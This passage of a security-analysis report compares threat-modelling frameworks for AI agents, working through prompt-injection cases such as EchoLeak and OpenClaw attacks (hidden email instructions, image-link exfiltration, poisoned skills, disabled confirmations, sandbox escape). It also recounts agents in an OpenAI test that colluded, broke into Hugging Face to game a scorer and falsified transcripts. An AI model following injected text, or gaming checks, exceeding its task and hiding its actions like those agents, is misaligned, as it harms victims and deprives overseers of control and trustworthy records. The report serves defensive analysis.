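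OWASP also has an older Top 10 for applications built on language models, whether or not they are agents. OWASP (2026) says the latest edition draws on thousands of real incidents and has more links to other frameworks, including ATLAS and the agentic list.

The ten agentic categories aren't all of the same kind. Goal hijack describes what an attacker does to the agent, supply chain describes where the problem gets in, and cascading failure describes what happens afterwards. A single incident could therefore involve all three. This overlap matters little in a checklist, but it makes incidents hard to count by category.

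### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. The Cloud Security Alliance published it in February 2025. It divides an agent system into seven layers and lists typical threats to each, about fifty in all:

| | Layer | What it contains | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
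| 1 | Foundation Models | The underlying AI model | Hidden triggers that change the model's behaviour |
| 2 | Data Operations | Databases, document stores and retrieval | Malicious content in the retrieval system |
| 3 | Agent Frameworks | Software for building agents | A compromised software library |
| 4 | Deployment and Infrastructure | The servers and cloud services that run the agent | Malicious code in a container image |
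| 5 | Evaluation and Observability | Testing, monitoring and logs | False data that hides an incident |
| 6 | Security and Compliance | Security controls across all the other layers | Evasion of an AI security tool |
| 7 | Agent Ecosystem | The applications and marketplaces where people use agents | An attacker changing an agent's goals |

To use MAESTRO, an analyst breaks the system into these layers and looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross between layers. The analyst then ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, plans defences, and keeps monitoring the system once the defences are in place.

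In Huang's example of a cross-layer threat, an attacker exploits a weakness in a container (layer 4) to reach a running agent, then plants false data in the agent's data store (layer 2). The next update trains the model on that data, which corrupts the model (layer 1). A team that examined only its own layer might see a minor container flaw, some odd records or a malfunctioning model without connecting it to the other layers. Huang names five kinds of cross-layer threat: supply chain attacks, lateral movement, privilege escalation, data leakage, and an agent's mistaken goals spreading to other agents.

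The layers make it easier to divide the work, but they don't separate the threats cleanly. Data poisoning appears in layers 1 and 2, and lateral movement in layer 4 and among the cross-layer threats. Prompt injection isn't in any of the seven threat lists. Huang mentions it later, as a threat to conversational agents that accept almost any input. An analyst who used only the layers would have to recognise it under another heading, such as goal manipulation.

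### STRIDE and ATFAA

Huang designed MAESTRO partly to fill gaps in older methods, including Microsoft's STRIDE. STRIDE sorts threats by what goes wrong, and its name comes from six categories:

- **Spoofing** is pretending to be another person, program or agent.
- **Tampering** is changing data, code or instructions without permission.
- **Repudiation** is denying an action when nobody can prove who took it.
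- **Information disclosure** is exposing data to someone who shouldn't see it.
- **Denial of service** is making a system unavailable or too slow to use.
- **Elevation of privilege** is gaining permissions one shouldn't have.

An analyst using STRIDE typically takes each part of a system in turn and considers whether any of the six categories of threat could occur there. Data poisoning is a form of tampering, so STRIDE's problem with AI-specific threats seems to be a lack of detail, though Huang argues that it lacks the scope for them. An analyst who has never heard of memory poisoning may not think of it on reading the word "tampering", though anyone familiar with the attack will know to file it there.

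*Securing Agentic AI* supports this reading. It presents ATFAA, the Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents, which has nine threats in five domains and gives every one of them a place in STRIDE:

| Domain | Threats | STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | T1 Reasoning path hijacking | Tampering |
| | T2 Objective function corruption and drift | Tampering |
| Temporal persistence | T3 Knowledge and memory poisoning, belief loops | Tampering, information disclosure |
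| Operational execution | T4 Unauthorized action execution | Elevation of privilege |
| | T5 Computational resource manipulation | Denial of service |
| Trust boundaries | T6 Identity spoofing and trust exploitation | Spoofing |
| | T7 Human-agent trust manipulation | Spoofing |
| Governance | T8 Oversight saturation | Denial of service |
| | T9 Governance evasion and obfuscation | Repudiation |

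ATFAA is most useful where it describes an unfamiliar form of a familiar category. In a belief loop, for example, an agent wrongly classifies an unauthorised login as acceptable, records that conclusion and later treats the record as evidence. In oversight saturation, an attacker generates so many trivial alerts that human reviewers miss the important one.

The STRIDE labels can mislead, though. EchoLeak fits T1, because outside text redirected Copilot's reasoning, and probably T4, because Copilot did something its user hadn't authorised. These placements, which are inferences from ATFAA's definitions, label EchoLeak as tampering and elevation of privilege, but both official vulnerability records describe it as information disclosure. ATFAA lists information disclosure only under memory poisoning.

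*Securing Agentic AI* drew its nine threats from a literature review, theoretical analysis and past incidents, and seven security and AI specialists reviewed them. The paper acknowledges that the threats were not tested extensively against live systems. Its risk ratings also need some caution, because some don't fit the scale. Likelihood runs from low to high, but T7 is rated "very high", and T1's detection difficulty is "severe", which isn't on that scale either.

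### MATRA and the OpenClaw case study

None of these frameworks can show how likely an attack is against a particular company's agent. *MATRA* (Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment; Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) offers a four-stage method for estimating this, adapted from US government guidance on risk assessment.

The analyst first draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and lists the assets that need protection. The system's owner then rates how harmful it would be if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. "Low" means limited harm and an easy recovery, while "high" means major disruption or loss from which the business may never recover. The owner considers accidents, but considers attackers only if they have a credible motive and a means of access. The worst outcomes become the harms to analyse.

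In the third stage, the analyst builds an attack tree for each harm. Bruce Schneier, one of Brodt's co-authors on the promptware chain, described attack trees in 1999. MATRA's version starts with the harm at the root and branches down to the objectives an attacker must achieve to cause it, the techniques for achieving each objective, and the specific routes each technique could take in this system. For example, "indirect prompt injection" is a technique, and "indirect prompt injection through a support email" is a route. The analyst takes candidate techniques from published catalogues, including those of OWASP and MITRE, and keeps the ones the system's architecture allows.

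The last stage is to estimate the risk. For each route, the analyst compares the attacker's skill with the skill the route requires and judges how likely the attempt is to get past existing defences. A lookup table turns the two judgements into a likelihood of low, moderate or high. An attacker needs only one route to each objective but must achieve every objective, so the calculation takes the highest likelihood among the routes and then the lowest among the objectives:

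likelihood of an objective = highest likelihood among its routes

likelihood of the harm = lowest likelihood among the objectives

risk = likelihood × impact

With low, moderate and high as 1, 2 and 3, risk runs from 1 (very low) to 9 (very high).

Both shortcuts introduce errors, in opposite directions. Suppose an attacker has two independent routes, each with a 50% chance of success. Trying both gives a 75% chance, but the rule gives 50%. If the attacker must instead achieve two independent objectives with a 50% chance each, the true chance is 25%, and the rule again gives 50%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the method can underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact. They recommend looking at all the open routes as well as the final score.

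The MATRA paper demonstrates its method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, browse the web, edit files, send messages and retain information. In the scenario, a lone developer runs an online booking business and uses OpenClaw for support email and technical chores. The agent takes instructions over Telegram and can reach the live customer database. By default, it runs without a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach). The analysis covers seven assets and nine harms, eight of which have a high impact.

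Van hamme and colleagues work through three of the harms in detail:

| Harm | Cause | Default risk | With sandbox only | Further controls | Risk with further controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data leaks | Malicious customer | 9 | 9 | List of permitted email recipients, and removal of suspicious web addresses from output | 3 |
| Booking system goes down | Competitor | 9 | 9 | Limits on database queries | 3 |
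| Booking records become corrupted | Accident | 6 | 6 | Read-only database account | 3 |

In the first case, a customer hides instructions in an attachment to a support email. The agent reads the instructions, looks up other customers' records and sends the records out. The sandbox prevents commands from connecting to the internet, but the agent's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox, so the agent can still email the data. It can also put the data in an image address, which Telegram loads automatically, much as in EchoLeak. The score falls only once further controls block both routes. The chance of a successful injection stays high throughout, because the agent has to read customers' emails to do its job.

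Sandboxing alone left the score unchanged in all three of *MATRA*'s detailed cases, although the abstract presents it as a control that reduces risk. This is partly because the scoring rule uses the highest likelihood of any route, so closing one of several equally easy routes doesn't change the score, though it leaves the attacker with fewer options. More usefully, the cases show that controls have to be placed where the harm occurs. The outage and the corrupted records needed different controls in the database, while the data leak needed controls on messages and output.

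The corrupted records can occur without an attacker. Suppose the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the agent leaves the word "unpaid" out of the database command and cancels paid bookings too. Of the suggested controls, holding each change until a person confirms it suits this developer better than a read-only account, which would prevent the mistake but also stop the agent from cancelling any bookings.

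The score for this accident also depends on MATRA's debatable choice to give each harm the highest impact rating from any cause. The impact table rates accidental damage to the database as moderate and deliberate damage as high, so the accident counts as high-impact and scores 6. If it kept its own moderate rating, it would score 4 by default and 2 with the read-only account.

All these figures are expert judgements, and Van hamme and colleagues didn't attack OpenClaw to check them. The drop from 9 to 3 means the analysts think the controls would make the leak unlikely, not that leaks would fall by two thirds. Van hamme and colleagues suggest using red-team results or operating logs to improve the estimates. The method's advantage is that anyone who disagrees can find the rating they dispute, change it and recalculate.

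### Filing EchoLeak

The table below places EchoLeak in five frameworks. Placements marked "published" come from a published analysis, and those marked "inferred" come from applying the framework's definitions to EchoLeak.

| Framework | Placement | Basis | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Initial Access, Execution, Defense Evasion, Collection, Exfiltration | Inferred from MITRE's definitions | The attacker's goals and methods | Order, location, likelihood |
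| Promptware chain | Initial Access, Privilege Escalation, Persistence, Actions on Objective | Published by Brodt and colleagues | An approximate order | Location, likelihood |
| OWASP agentic list | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | Published by Sotiropoulos and colleagues | The main cause | Order, location, likelihood |
| MAESTRO | Data leakage across layers 1, 2, 6 and 7 | Inferred from Huang's descriptions | Location | Order, likelihood |
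| Attack tree | Copilot obeys the email, and data leaves through an image or link | Inferred, following MATRA's tree for the customer data leak | Causes, routes, likelihood | Exact timing, easy comparison with other companies |

MITRE's definition of Defense Evasion covers avoiding AI-enabled security software, which fits the wording that got the email past Microsoft's classifier. The evasion happened before Copilot read the email, although ATLAS puts Defense Evasion three columns after Execution. Exfiltration fits less neatly, because MITRE introduces it as stealing AI artifacts or information about the AI system, and this attacker wanted ordinary company documents. The longer definition also mentions stealing data from a network, so most analysts would probably choose that column anyway.

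Brodt and colleagues count four stages for EchoLeak, but two of them are doubtful. They classify the automatic mixing of outside email with internal documents as privilege escalation, but this was how Copilot's retrieval normally worked, not a jailbreak. They also count persistence, the fourth stage of the chain, because the email waits in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it. But that wait happens before the first stage, Initial Access, is complete, since that stage ends when the instructions first reach the model.

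OWASP's single label is easy to remember and identifies the decisive failure, that Copilot took instructions from an outsider's email. But it leaves out the image that carried the data away, so someone who knew only the label might work on detecting injected instructions and still let the chat window load images from anywhere.

Two analyses that use OWASP's older list for language models show how much the filing depends on the analyst. Reddy and Gujral label each step separately and use five categories: prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, sensitive information disclosure and overreliance. In the discoverers' own account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) gives three codes (LLM01, LLM02 and LLM04) and considers LLM01, prompt injection, the best fit. The two sets of labels can't be compared directly because Ravia doesn't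 specify which edition of the list the codes come from. LLM02 is insecure output handling in the 2023 edition, which Reddy and Gujral use, but sensitive information disclosure in the 2025 edition.

Ravia also argues that prompt injection is too broad a category and proposes a narrower one, "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares this to buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Programmers had long known about them, but singling out stack overflows as a type helped them develop a specific defence. Dividing a category makes sense when the narrower type has its own remedy. Ravia's employer sells protection against scope violations, so it has a commercial interest in the term, but the proposed rule is clear enough for others to test: text from outside the company shouldn't determine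 what the model does with data from inside it.

In MAESTRO, the planted email and the stolen documents belong to Data Operations (layer 2), the model's failure to separate instructions from data belongs to Foundation Models (layer 1), and the classifier that missed the email belongs to Security and Compliance (layer 6). The chat window has no obvious place, but Agent Ecosystem (layer 7) is the closest because users interact with the agent there. A company can use this filing to see which teams need to be involved, but not which event had to come first.

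An attack tree for EchoLeak could look like this, with illustrative likelihoods on MATRA's scale:

- **Harm: an outsider obtains confidential documents through Copilot.** Both objectives are necessary.
  - **Copilot follows the outsider's instructions.** Either route is enough.
    - The instructions arrive by email: high.
    - The instructions arrive in a shared document: moderate.
  - **The data leaves the company.** Either route is enough.
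    - The chat window loads an image automatically: high.
    - The employee clicks on a link: moderate.

Both objectives have a high likelihood and the impact is high, so the risk is 9. Blocking images but not links lowers the second objective's likelihood to moderate and the risk to 6. If blocking both makes that objective unlikely, the risk falls to 3. The company could instead stop Copilot from using outside email, an option that Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft reportedly introduced. That would lower the first objective's likelihood to moderate, because shared documents would remain a possible route for the attack, but Copilot would also miss legitimate messages from customers.

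The tree includes only the attack routes the analyst has thought of. An analyst who hadn't thought of the image route before Aim Labs reported it would have started with a risk of 6, and might have concluded that training employees not to click on links was enough.

### Choosing a design

The OWASP list is a sensible place to start for a team reviewing its first agent. Its ten items are few enough for developers to learn and a manager to check, but the list can't show which matters most for a given agent. OWASP publishes advice on design, access controls and testing separately, most recently in *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (November 2026). STRIDE is about as quick to learn and also covers ordinary software, but applying it to agents requires someone on the team who already knows how they fail. ATFAA's nine threats can provide some of that knowledge.

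MAESTRO suits a large system whose models, data and infrastructure belong to different teams. Each team can examine its own layer, but the company also needs someone responsible for threats that cross layers, as EchoLeak would have. ATLAS is better for recording incidents and writing detection rules because its numbered techniques let organisations compare what they have seen. The promptware chain is more useful for explaining an attack to people who think of prompt injection as a single event, as long as they don't take the order of its stages literally.

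An attack tree is the best of these designs for deciding which controls to buy for one agent. It is the only one that can show that a sandbox still allows a leak. But it requires detailed knowledge of the system and many expert judgements, and the company has to revise it whenever the agent gains a new tool. MATRA has had only one published demonstration, on a single agent, and Van hamme and colleagues say the method may need extensions for systems of several communicating agents.

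Teams can combine these designs. MATRA uses lists and matrices to fill in the branches of its trees, so an attack missing from all of those catalogues may also be missing from the tree. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts 470 security advisories about OpenClaw by both architectural layer and attack technique, so that each record shows where the weakness was and how an attacker could exploit it.

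## Case reports and what they add to a matrix

A case report describes a single attack from start to finish, and MITRE expands ATLAS largely by drawing on such reports. A report may give MITRE's editors a new technique, a new example of an old one, or grounds for raising a maturity label. It also records the order of events, which the matrix leaves out.

### MITRE's OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant from MATRA's case study, spread quickly in early 2026, and researchers soon began publishing attacks on it. MITRE (2026) examined four of them:

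| Date | Case | How the attack starts | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Exposed control interfaces | The attacker finds an OpenClaw control panel open to the internet | Credentials for connected services, and full control of the container the agent runs in |
| 26 January | Poisoned skill | The user installs a skill (an add-on for the agent) that contains a hidden prompt | The ability to run code on the user's computer |
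| 1 February | One-click takeover | The user clicks a malicious link | Control of the user's computer, after changing the agent's settings and escaping its sandbox |
| 3 February | Remote control by prompt injection | The agent reads a malicious web page | Lasting instructions in the agent's system prompt, and a channel for sending new ones |

MITRE published its findings on 9 February, 15 days after the first case. This was much faster than ATLAS's addition of memory poisoning, which had taken about a year. The investigation appears to be the first of the Rapid Response Reports that Cunningham and Dotter describe as a faster way of analysing new attacks.

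MITRE calls the cases "critical incidents", but its summaries mention no attackers other than the researchers. In the poisoned-skill case, the researchers exploited flaws in the skill registry's programming interface, and the skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. The case shows how easily an attacker could make a malicious skill look trustworthy, but the download figure is not a reliable count of victims.

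PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS cases, labels the exposed-interfaces case an exercise and shows it as ten steps, each using a different technique. By ATLAS's definitions, searching the internet for open control panels is Reconnaissance, reading passwords from the agent's configuration file is Credential Access, and prompting the agent to run its skills is Execution.

MITRE then drew the routes from all four cases in one attack graph. Its Attack Flow tool turns evidence from an incident into this kind of diagram. A flow keeps information that the matrix loses. In the one-click case, for example, the attacker first changes the agent's settings so that it no longer asks the user for confirmation, and can then run commands outside the sandbox. The matrix records these steps as separate cells, "Modify AI Agent Configuration" and "Escape to Host". The flow also shows that the first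 step prepares the way for the second, so a reader can tell that protecting the settings would obstruct the rest of this route.

MITRE reports finding seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but its table lists fourteen techniques and doesn't mark which seven are new. At least four of the fourteen were already in ATLAS. One is prompt injection, and the other three were added with the agent techniques of autumn 2025: poisoning an agent's context, changing its configuration and sending data out through its tools. Escape to Host is probably one of the seven, since Civic Tech Field Guide lists it among the additions of February 2026.

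The word "unique" is also hard to reconcile with MITRE's remark that all the techniques are fairly mature and have been demonstrated or put to real use elsewhere. Most likely, OpenClaw drew attention to techniques that also work on other agents. A matrix needs techniques of this kind, because a method that works on only one product is closer to a procedure than a technique.

The table has two gaps that may reflect the speed of the work. It has no row for Command and Control, although MITRE named the fourth case after that tactic. Defenders learned about the one-click takeover quickly, but the table also lacks defences for three techniques used in it (malicious links, Escape to Host and changes to the agent's configuration). MITRE marks these as "still under investigation".

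### Chokepoints from four cases

In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) writes that mapping the cases and drawing the attack flow let the team deduce "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". MITRE's report names direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to an agent's configuration as common techniques. It suggests that defenders can use the most frequent techniques to decide which weaknesses to address first.

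Strictly speaking, a chokepoint is a technique that every route to the harm uses, so blocking it blocks them all. A common technique may not be a chokepoint. Three of the four OpenClaw attacks work by giving the agent a prompt, but the one-click takeover, as MITRE summarises it, doesn't need one. The malicious page makes the user's browser send a request to OpenClaw's gateway that changes the settings for the attacker, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection wouldn't stop it.

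Studying more cases can only shorten a list of chokepoints. If T₁ is the set of techniques in the first case, T₂ the set in the second and so on, then the candidates after n cases are the techniques that all of them share:

chokepoints = T₁ ∩ T₂ ∩ … ∩ Tₙ

Each further case either leaves this set unchanged or shrinks it. A list based on four cases is therefore probably too long, and defenders who rely on it may leave other routes unprotected.

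Four cases are also weak evidence of how often attackers use a technique. These four are weaknesses in one product, from a ten-day period, that researchers thought worth publishing, so they aren't a random sample of attacks on OpenClaw. Even if they were, a technique that appeared in all four could feature in fewer than half of all attacks. If 47% of attacks used it, four random attacks would all include it about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the usual 95% standard of confidence can't exclude a share that low. By the same arithmetic, a technique absent from all four could feature in 53% of attacks.

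MITRE also proposes using a technique's maturity as a proxy for its real-world likelihood, but a technique may be labelled "demonstrated" only because researchers took an interest in it.

The list is still useful to people who run OpenClaw. They have good reason to keep the control panel off the internet and to stop the agent from changing its own settings, regardless of what share of attacks depends on these weaknesses. A company that wants to find the chokepoints in its own deployment would do better with an attack tree like MATRA's.

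### Thirty-six promptware cases

Brodt and colleagues worked with a larger collection, 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, and recorded which of the seven promptware stages occurred in each. The first six columns below give their figures, and the last two are calculated from those figures.

| Period | Cases | 2 stages | 3 stages | 4 stages | 5 stages | 4 or more | Average |
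|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) | 2.67 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 (58%) | 3.75 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 (71%) | 3.95 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 (61%) | 3.78 |

The abstract of Brodt and colleagues' paper reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, while the introduction reports at least 15. Counting the cases in the paper's case-by-case table gives 22, which matches its totals by period. The figure of 15 covers only 2025 and January 2026. Both statements are technically true because they say "at least", but the paper is also inconsistent elsewhere. It gives the number of 2024 cases with persistence as five in one place and six in another, and the case table supports five.

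All 36 cases include Initial Access and Actions on Objective, so each has at least two stages, and none has more than five. Privilege Escalation occurs in 33 cases, Persistence in 17, Lateral Movement in 11, Command and Control in two and Reconnaissance in one. The evidence for Persistence, where attackers plant lasting instructions, is therefore fairly broad, while the evidence for Reconnaissance is a single demonstration.

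Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have steadily come to cover more of the chain. The figures do rise, but mostly between 2023 and 2024, and 2023 has only three cases. After that, the average barely changes, from 3.75 to 3.95 stages. The share of cases with four or more stages rises from 58% to 71%, but it would have stayed flat if three of the 21 later cases had scored one stage lower.

Some of the scores could easily have been lower. For example, EchoLeak's four stages include persistence, a doubtful label for an email waiting in a mailbox. Brodt and colleagues count this type of persistence in eight other cases. The label fits some of them, such as the Morris II worm, whose instructions stay in an email database and can take effect again. Removing this type of persistence from all nine cases is therefore a harsh test, and it reduces the number of attacks with four or more stages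 from 22 to 17. Those 17 include 5 of the 12 cases from 2024 and 12 of the 21 later ones. The proportion still rises over time, but the claim that longer chains have become routine is weaker.

The trend also depends on who produced the cases, most of which are researchers' demonstrations. An exception is the Freysa heist of November 2024, in which someone persuaded an AI agent to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency on the 482nd attempt. One researcher, Johann Rehberger, is the source for 12 of the 36 cases. Another three come from groups that included Ben Nassi, who co-wrote the promptware paper. All three are five-stage attacks, and one of them is the only case with Reconnaissance. Eight of the 21 latest cases date from August 2025. Researchers get more credit for showing something new, so once simple data theft had become familiar, they had reason to look for attacks that persist or spread.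 Criminals don't have that incentive and may settle for the shortest chain that works.

Newer products also make longer chains possible. An attacker can't plant instructions in a chatbot's memory if it has none, and an attack can't spread between agents if the product has only one. Coding assistants, which can run code and often have access to passwords, account for seven of the 21 latest cases and none of the earlier ones. The trend may therefore be due to companies giving their products more tools and memory, rather than to attackers becoming more skilled.

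Comparing attacks on the same product would help separate the two explanations, but the collection allows few such comparisons. Two attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, one in August 2024 and EchoLeak in June 2025, each had four stages. Attacks on Anthropic's computer-using version of Claude had three stages in October 2024 and four in December 2025. Attacks on ChatGPT reached five stages in October 2024 and again in January 2026. These pairs show little lengthening, which suggests that the mix of products accounts for much of the trend.

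An attack with a longer chain isn't necessarily worse. A demonstration against Devin, an AI software engineer, scores only three stages, even though it ended with ordinary malware connected to the attacker's server, because that outcome falls outside the chain.

The coding best supports the more modest conclusion that researchers have made attacks persist and spread in widely used products. Defences against the later stages of an attack are scarce. Brodt and colleagues found three types of defence against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance.

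The fourth OpenClaw case, dated just after their collection ends, also bears on their claim that command and control requires persistence. The attacker first plants lasting instructions in the agent's future system prompts and can then send it new commands from a remote server. This is the order they predict, and they didn't use this attack to build the chain. However, it is only one case, and conventional code helped set up the attack.

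### The break-in at Hugging Face

In all the cases described so far, a person initiated the attack, either a criminal or a researcher acting as one. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company without anyone telling them to.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software flaws, with tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They found working credentials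 online, ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and moved further into its systems.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say they note every redaction that was important to their conclusions. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their scope excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The sequence of events in their report is therefore limited by that scope, and a fuller account could begin with a different step.

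The first accounts of the Hugging Face incident were even less complete. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), released on 27 July, describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox and states that no human directed the attack. A month later, Wijk and colleagues described hundreds of agents, running on several models, that shared tools and gave one another assignments. An analyst who filed the case from the July account alone would have missed the coordination between agents. Any rapid report, including MITRE's on OpenClaw, risks similar omissions.

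### Which columns fit without a human attacker

The columns of ATLAS are based on the assumption that the attacker is outside the AI system. The table below compares several columns with the break-in, using placements inferred from MITRE's definitions.

| ATLAS column | What the agents did | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Credential Access | Found working Hugging Face credentials | Good |
| Execution | Ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers | Good |
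| Lateral Movement | Moved to other parts of its infrastructure | Good |
| Collection | Looked for records of other ExploitGym runs | Good |
| Defense Evasion | Tried to falsify the record of their own actions | Partial, because they wanted to fool a scorer rather than security staff |
| Command and Control | Assigned one another work on the message board | Poor, because no outsider had compromised them |
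| AI Model Access | Nothing | None, because the model was the attacker |

From Hugging Face's side, this was a recognisable intrusion, and the matrix columns describe it much as they would a human attacker's. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes this view, arguing that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but the individual moves were not. Two security companies also found the existing categories usable. Deepwatch classified the agents' way in under an ATLAS technique for supply chain compromise and listed the "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" as the intrusion set, a field that normally holds a group of human attackers. Secure Blink mapped the event to ATT&CK but presented the result as its own hypothesis, since neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had published a mapping.

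The columns fit less well from OpenAI's side, because nobody broke into OpenAI to start the attack or hijacked its agents. The promptware chain doesn't apply at all, because it begins when an attacker's instructions enter the model's context.

The messages on the board are harder to place in a matrix. Many agents joined the attack only after reading messages from other agents, which had no authority to direct them. This resembles indirect prompt injection, and one of the remedies is similar. In *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, Kovacs (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to train models to distrust instructions from other agents outside approved channels. But this case looks more like recruitment than deception. By Wijk and colleagues' account, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway because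 they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat and because they were inclined to help their peers.

*Signals in the Noise* considered such attacks about two weeks before the test began. In it, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) ask how outsiders could detect an AI system acting beyond human control, drawing on a literature review and 14 expert interviews. They think the logic of a matrix transfers well to this problem, because it sorts observable behaviour into categories that analysts can search and compare, though AI systems would need techniques of their own. They consider the kill chain the least transferable of the three frameworks they examine, because it assumes a sequence that an autonomous system may not follow. (The third is the Diamond Model, which describes an attack by its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim.)

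They had no confirmed case to test this on, and the break-in only partly supports them. Inside OpenAI, agents worked on several ways of cheating at once, some of them in large groups, and no single sequence describes what they did. At Hugging Face, however, the agents followed the familiar order of gaining access, running code and then spreading.

Bollinger and colleagues also predicted that a misaligned AI inside an organisation would skip ATT&CK's first three columns (Reconnaissance, Resource Development and Initial Access), because it already has legitimate access. The agents did start inside OpenAI's systems, but they still had to find a way into Hugging Face's. Those columns therefore apply to the attack on Hugging Face but not to the agents' activity inside OpenAI, so an analyst has to specify whose systems the matrix describes.

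Two other ideas in the paper hold up well. The first is a new tactic, Capability Concealment, which covers an AI that gives its overseers plausible explanations while hiding what it is doing. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some falsified actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer rather than people, so the tactic would need a slightly wider definition. The second idea is that an attack far more sophisticated than its objective deserves suspicion, since few human groups would break into a company to learn how a test is marked.

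The agents' reasoning also gave the investigators unusually direct evidence of motive. Analysts normally have to infer attackers' goals from their actions, and one of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees doubted that anyone could detect an AI's goals at all. Without access to the transcripts, Hugging Face could have filled in the technique cells from its own logs, but it would have had to infer the reason for the attack.

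### How official bodies have classified it

MITRE doesn't appear to have published a classification of the break-in. Its summary of the October 2026 ATT&CK release mentions attacks on US water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, but not this break-in, which would fit more naturally in ATLAS, a matrix with its own releases.

US agencies have since defined a category that suits it, the control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. In a control incident, agents take significant "uninstructed actions" that breach the limits their operator set on the task or the measures that keep the agents under human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent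 to take it. The agencies don't treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident, because an agent that obeys an attacker's text is following instructions.

By this definition the break-in was a control incident at OpenAI, although NIST doesn't seem to have formally labelled it as one. For Hugging Face it was an ordinary cybersecurity incident. NIST, NSA and CISA allow an event to be both, and explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An attack matrix describes cybersecurity incidents well. To describe the control incident, OpenAI would also need to record which limit the agents crossed and which safeguard failed, and ATLAS has no columns for those.

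The boundary between the two categories is less clear for individual agents. Nobody instructed the group, but some agents were following assignments from others. The definition doesn't make clear whether an agent that has gone beyond its task counts as an adversary to the agents it recruits. An analyst would have to settle that to decide whether to file the messages on the board as attacks or as part of one shared failure. Accidental failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong records, also have no attacker, but they don't usually involve stolen access or an outside target.

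The Hugging Face investigation gives a rate, which is rare in a case report. Of 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was under way, more than 90% quickly joined in. That is strong evidence of what those models did in that setting, but not of how often agents attack in other tests or at other companies. MITRE's summaries of the OpenClaw cases give no rate. Any one of these reports is enough to prove that an attack is possible and to show one order in which its steps can happen. To estimate how common such attacks are, or how many are missing from the matrix, researchers would also need data on failed attempts and unreported attacks.

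## Red-team tests and the parts of a matrix that benchmarks reach

Unlike most case reports, red-team tests can measure how often an attack succeeds, because the testers know how many times they tried it. The tests are also a source of new categories for frameworks. But the success rate depends on how the testers set up the test, and people decide where one category ends and another begins.

### How Microsoft's findings became categories

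In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team published a taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents, meaning the ways these systems can go wrong with or without an attacker. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team catalogued failures from tests of the company's own agents, refined the list with other Microsoft groups and interviewed outside developers. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, covers "current and envisaged future" systems, so some of its categories were predictions.

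The taxonomy has 27 failure modes in four groups:

| | Security: the system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability | Safety: users or society come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Novel: unique to agents | 6, such as an attacker adding a malicious agent to a group | 4, such as staff forgetting how to do work they have handed to agents |
| Existing: also found in other AI systems, but more serious in agents | 10, such as memory poisoning and indirect prompt injection | 7, such as hallucinations |

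All six novel security failures concern systems with several agents. In one hypothetical example, an attacker adds ten agents to a system that decides by consensus, and all ten vote the same way.

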